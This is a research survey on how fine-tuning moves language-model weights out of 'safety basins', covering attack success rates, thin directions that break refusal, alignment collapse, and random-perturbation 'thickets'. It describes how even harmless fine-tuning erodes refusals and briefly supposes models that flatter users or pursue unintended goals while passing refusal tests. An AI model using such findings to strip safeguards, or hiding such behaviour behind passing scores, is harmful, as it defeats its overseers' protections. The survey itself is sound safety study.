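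The VISAGE score can rank models differently from an ordinary safety test. Llama 2 failed on 0.19 per cent of 520 harmful requests and Llama 3 failed on 0.38 per cent, but Llama 3 had the higher VISAGE score.

Fine-tuning can leave a model with a smaller basin around its new weights. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 3,000 harmless instruction-following examples, chosen either at random or by gradient size, which measures how strongly an example would change the weights. The "moderate" examples are those with gradient sizes closest to the median.

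| Model | Fine-tuning examples | VISAGE | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 78.5 | 2.1% |
| | Random | 57.0 | 12.7% |
| | Moderate | 65.5 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| | Random | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| | Moderate | 59.3 | 4.9% |

The size of the basin after fine-tuning therefore depends on the examples, even when all of them are harmless.

Changing the weights affects particular jailbreaks more than it affects refusal. Peng and colleagues found that a slight random change to the weights made many existing jailbreak prompts much less effective, although they warn that attackers could design prompts that work on several altered copies of the model. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that separately pretrained models fail on different jailbreaks.

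### How much of the edge comes from the scoring

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found similar basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge. But the basins appeared mainly when a test marked each answer right or wrong. When they measured the probability of the right answer instead, the landscape was smooth.

Suppose a model either refuses a request or complies, whichever is more probable. If the probability of refusing falls from 99 to 51 per cent, the model still refuses, and a test that counts refusals shows no change. If it falls to 49 per cent, the model complies. Two models in the flat part of a basin can therefore be at very different distances from failure.

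Chen and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the basins. Inside the basins, models often worded their answers differently but still answered correctly, so the stability went beyond the choice of individual words. The basins were also wider in larger models. In a model with half a billion weights, performance changed smoothly with distance. Factors other than size also mattered, since Mistral's safety basin was much smaller than its basin for general abilities, while the two basins were about the same size in Llama and Qwen.

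Some safety-trained models tolerate less. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, report that light noise in the weights, or storing them with less precision, can substantially weaken refusals. They propose a short extra stage after ordinary safety training. A program nudges the weights by a small random amount βv, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compares the safety-training loss f at the two points. It then moves the weights against the estimated gradient

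[f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v

These steps use losses measured at slightly changed weights, so they lower the average loss around the current weights, not just the loss at the current weights. Liu and colleagues prove that one such step makes the model more robust to random noise if ordinary training has converged, the loss is smooth and the step is small enough.

### Wide in random directions, thin in others

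Robustness to random noise doesn't guarantee robustness to fine-tuning. A random step spreads its length over every dimension, so in n dimensions a step of length r typically moves r/√n along any direction chosen in advance. For a model with 7 billion weights, √n is about 83,700, so a random step of length 100 typically moves about 0.0012 along any such direction.

Suppose that refusal fails once the weights have moved a distance of 1 within a small set of thin directions, and that movement in all other directions is harmless. Fine-tuning that moves the weights straight along a thin direction then breaks refusal after a step of length 1. The table shows how long a random step would have to be to break it.

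| Thin directions, out of 7 billion | Random step that typically reaches the edge |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 83,700 |
| 1,000 | 2,650 |
| 1,000,000 | 84 |

Even with a million thin directions, a random test would overstate the distance to the nearest edge 84 times. Different random steps would also agree almost perfectly, reaching the edge at lengths that vary by only about 0.07 per cent. Peng and colleagues found that a few random directions gave a stable score, and Chen and colleagues found that different directions gave nearly identical landscapes. That agreement is what one would expect from a very uneven region as well as from an even one. (Estimates of local volume have the opposite problem, because they tend to miss rare directions that are unusually long.)

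Chen and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight of Qwen2.5-7B, which moved the weights a total distance of more than 800. They found with 99 per cent confidence that over 90 per cent of random directions left the model's safety score unchanged. Testing 44 random directions without a failure would be enough to support that claim, but it does not cover directions that random sampling almost never finds. When they searched for the worst direction instead, every ability they tested collapsed at the shortest distance they tried.

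Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's long-context version was about as safe as a random one. Fine-tuning on general instructions that differed from the original training data moved the weights in a direction where the basin was narrower. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved them in a direction where the model quickly lost its refusals but kept its mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

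In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared harmful directions with the alignment direction, which runs from a base model's weights to those of its safety-trained version. Llama-2-7B tolerated much larger moves along the alignment direction than along the harmful ones. They call this shape a "narrow safety basin" and propose penalising fine-tuning movement at right angles to the alignment direction. In tests where up to a fifth of the training data was harmful, the penalty reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 21.5 to 4.1 per cent, and accuracy on the intended task stayed at about 83 per cent.

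The unevenness is well supported, but Yang and colleagues' explanation for it is less convincing. They point out that harmful directions are almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, where 0 is exactly perpendicular. But random directions are also almost perpendicular to it, and the models tolerate long steps in those, so being perpendicular can't be what makes a direction harmful. The penalty may work partly by discouraging most kinds of movement, which keeps the weights near their starting point.

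### How harmless training could reach the edge

If fine-tuning on harmless data moved the weights at random, it would almost never go far in a thin direction. Yet such fine-tuning often weakens refusals. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation that relies on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. It requires three conditions:

1. A few directions account for nearly all of the model's sensitivity in some alignment skill, such as refusing harmful requests.
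2. Fine-tuning starts out at nearly right angles to those directions.
3. The fine-tuning loss curves in such a way that the path of training bends towards them.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Let w affect only the new task and s affect only safety, and let both start at 0. Suppose that the fine-tuning loss is −w + 0.1·w·s and the alignment loss is 4s². At the start, the fine-tuning loss has no slope in the s direction, so the first step changes only w. Once w has grown, the second term pushes s below 0. After training for a time t (the number of steps multiplied by their size), w is about t and s is about −0.05t². The alignment loss is then

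4 × (0.05t²)² = 0.01t⁴

The damage is 0.01 at time 1, 0.16 at time 2 and about 0.8 at time 3. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so a model can seem stable for a while and then deteriorate quickly.

Springer and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the alignment loss grows at least in proportion to the fourth power of training time. The proof covers only early training and assumes that the starting model already gives exactly the answers its developers want, though the researchers say weaker assumptions suffice. If fine-tuning has a component in a sensitive direction from the first step, the loss grows with the square of time, which is larger than the fourth power at the beginning.

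The decline they call inevitable is so only where the three conditions hold. Their experiments support the first condition. In two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, a few directions dominated the measured sensitivity. They also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved in its sensitive directions. When fine-tuning had changed all the weights, this distance mostly separated harmless data sets from damaging ones, including some of the kind that causes emergent misalignment. The pattern was unclear for LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights. They didn't measure the bending because that would take too much computation, so the fourth-power law remains a theoretical result.

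### Directions that safety shares with other skills

If only a few directions matter for safety, developers might protect a model by blocking weight changes along them. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such directions are specific to safety. For five Llama and Qwen models, the researchers identified the directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and split each resulting weight change into the part along those directions and the rest.

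Harmful changes were no more concentrated in those directions than useful changes were. But the part of a change that lay along them improved mathematics more than an equally large part in random directions, and it also increased harmful behaviour more. When the training data mixed mathematics with harmful answers, removing that part reduced both harmful behaviour and mathematical skill.

Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the main directions of different kinds of training overlapped. If harmful training simply reversed safety training, the directions for those two should have overlapped most, but they never did, and in some cases they overlapped least. The researchers conclude that the directions reflect the model's general capacity to learn. This is a problem for Yang and colleagues, who treat movement along the alignment direction as safe.

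It is easier to reconcile with the account of alignment collapse. Refusal could depend on a few sensitive directions that other skills also use, which would help explain why training on those skills damages it. The experiments rule out only a simple separation, in which safety has its own set of straight directions. They don't show that every way of protecting safety must reduce other skills as much.

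### Losing the refusal but keeping the knowledge

A model can also stop refusing while still recognising which requests are harmful. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after brief fine-tuning on harmless data. In the worst case, the attack success rate rose from near 0 to 85.7 per cent, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent.

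Guo and colleagues used the model's output layer to read the signals at intermediate layers and find out what had changed. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying internal activity between the original and fine-tuned models showed that the last layer had the most control over which signal ended up stronger. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly disrupts the route from the model's recognition of harm to its answer.

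This would explain why refusals are easy to restore. A few safety examples brought them back, and starting each answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without changing any weights. The second result is weaker evidence, because a language model tends to continue a refusal that has already begun, whether or not it has recognised the request as harmful.

Guo and colleagues also measured how much small weight changes affected refusals. Safety training had made the model about a hundred times less sensitive to these changes in most layers. Fine-tuning then made one part of the last layer 11.2 times as sensitive for refusals, but only 1.2 times as sensitive for science questions. A developer who measured sensitivity only before fine-tuning could therefore underestimate the danger, because sensitivity can increase as the weights move.

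A model can therefore leave the safety basin and still retain what it learned in safety training. Staying inside the basin also doesn't show that a model is aligned. A model could refuse every request on the test and still flatter its users or pursue an unintended goal in a long task, and neither behaviour would affect a VISAGE score based on refusals.

### Task experts around pretrained weights

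The experiments so far mostly start from a safety-trained model and ask what it keeps. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, asked what a model can gain from a random move. They defined solution density as the chance that random noise ε improves a model's score s by at least a margin m:

density(m) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m

Gan and Isola added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Changes that improved performance on reasoning tasks were rare around the small models but common around the large ones. They describe a neighbourhood where such improvements are common as a thicket of task experts. A change that helped with one task often hurt another. In a much smaller network trained to continue curves, thickets formed after pretraining on many kinds of curve, but not after pretraining on straight lines alone.

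Gan and Isola then tried thousands of random changes to the weights, kept the 50 that scored best on a small set of examples, and combined the resulting models' answers by vote. This was about as effective as standard post-training methods, but part of the gain was superficial. For one model, voting reached 86.7 per cent on school mathematics problems, of which 12.3 points came from problems the original model had got wrong and 19.0 from answers it had got right but put in the wrong format.

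Voting can produce similar gains without any experts in weight space. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and gave each copy of a model a fixed random bias towards some tokens over others. They selected the best copies and combined their answers by voting, as before. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent. The same number of random weight changes gave 74.7 per cent, and five times as many gave 80.7.

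So the success of voting is poor evidence about the shape of weight space. This suggests a more modest interpretation of the density measurements but doesn't refute them, since they concern single models. Dufour and colleagues found that small weight changes act largely by shifting the model's preferences between tokens, so some "experts" may be the same model with slightly different wording.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer a related explanation for the thickets. They found that adding one vector to each layer's activations, the same for every input, can achieve most of what fine-tuning does. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, these vectors raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent, compared with 74.5 for LoRA. On this account, pretraining has already built the skill, and the vectors only bring it out.

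For nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or format, they measured how precise the push had to be. The push typically kept at least 90 per cent of its effect when they made it 20 per cent weaker or 34 per cent stronger, or turned it by up to 34 degrees. They also trained a push for each behaviour with three different seeds and tested points on the straight lines between the resulting pushes. The weakest point on these lines typically kept 99 per cent of the effect, so the good pushes for one behaviour formed a connected region. However, this region contains pushes to one frozen model, not separately trained weights.

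Gröger and colleagues propose that a random weight change finds an expert when it has the same effect as a good push. If so, behaviours that tolerate less precise pushes should have more experts around them. In the eight models where their random search found any experts, it succeeded in 17 per cent of the quarter of cases with the widest regions and in none of the quarter with the narrowest. The search found no experts in any model for the three behaviours with the narrowest regions.

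### From density of skill to density of alignment

These results don't show how densely aligned models lie around a pretrained one. *Neural Thickets* tested mathematics, coding, story writing and chemistry, but not honesty or refusal. The finding that most random moves preserve refusal comes from models that had already had safety training, so it doesn't show that random moves away from a base model would often create refusal.

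Results for skills may not generalise to alignment, because some behaviours have such narrow regions that random search found no experts for them, even in models where it found experts for others. Alignment also requires many behaviours at once. Suppose that 30 per cent of random weight changes improve honesty, 30 per cent improve refusal, and so on for ten such properties. If the improvements are independent, only about six changes in a million improve all ten. Gan and Isola found specialists, which suggests that this is a real problem, although good models would be more common if the properties tended to improve together.

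Even a dense thicket of well-behaved models would give only limited support to Wentworth's case for alignment by default, because a neighbourhood that contains many different behaviours may contain many unwanted ones too. Post-training could then reach good behaviour with a small move, but an equally small move in another direction could reach unwanted behaviour. Which of them it reached would depend on the examples and tests that guided it, and no test of alignment is as reliable as the known answers that Gan and Isola used to select the models that were best at mathematics.
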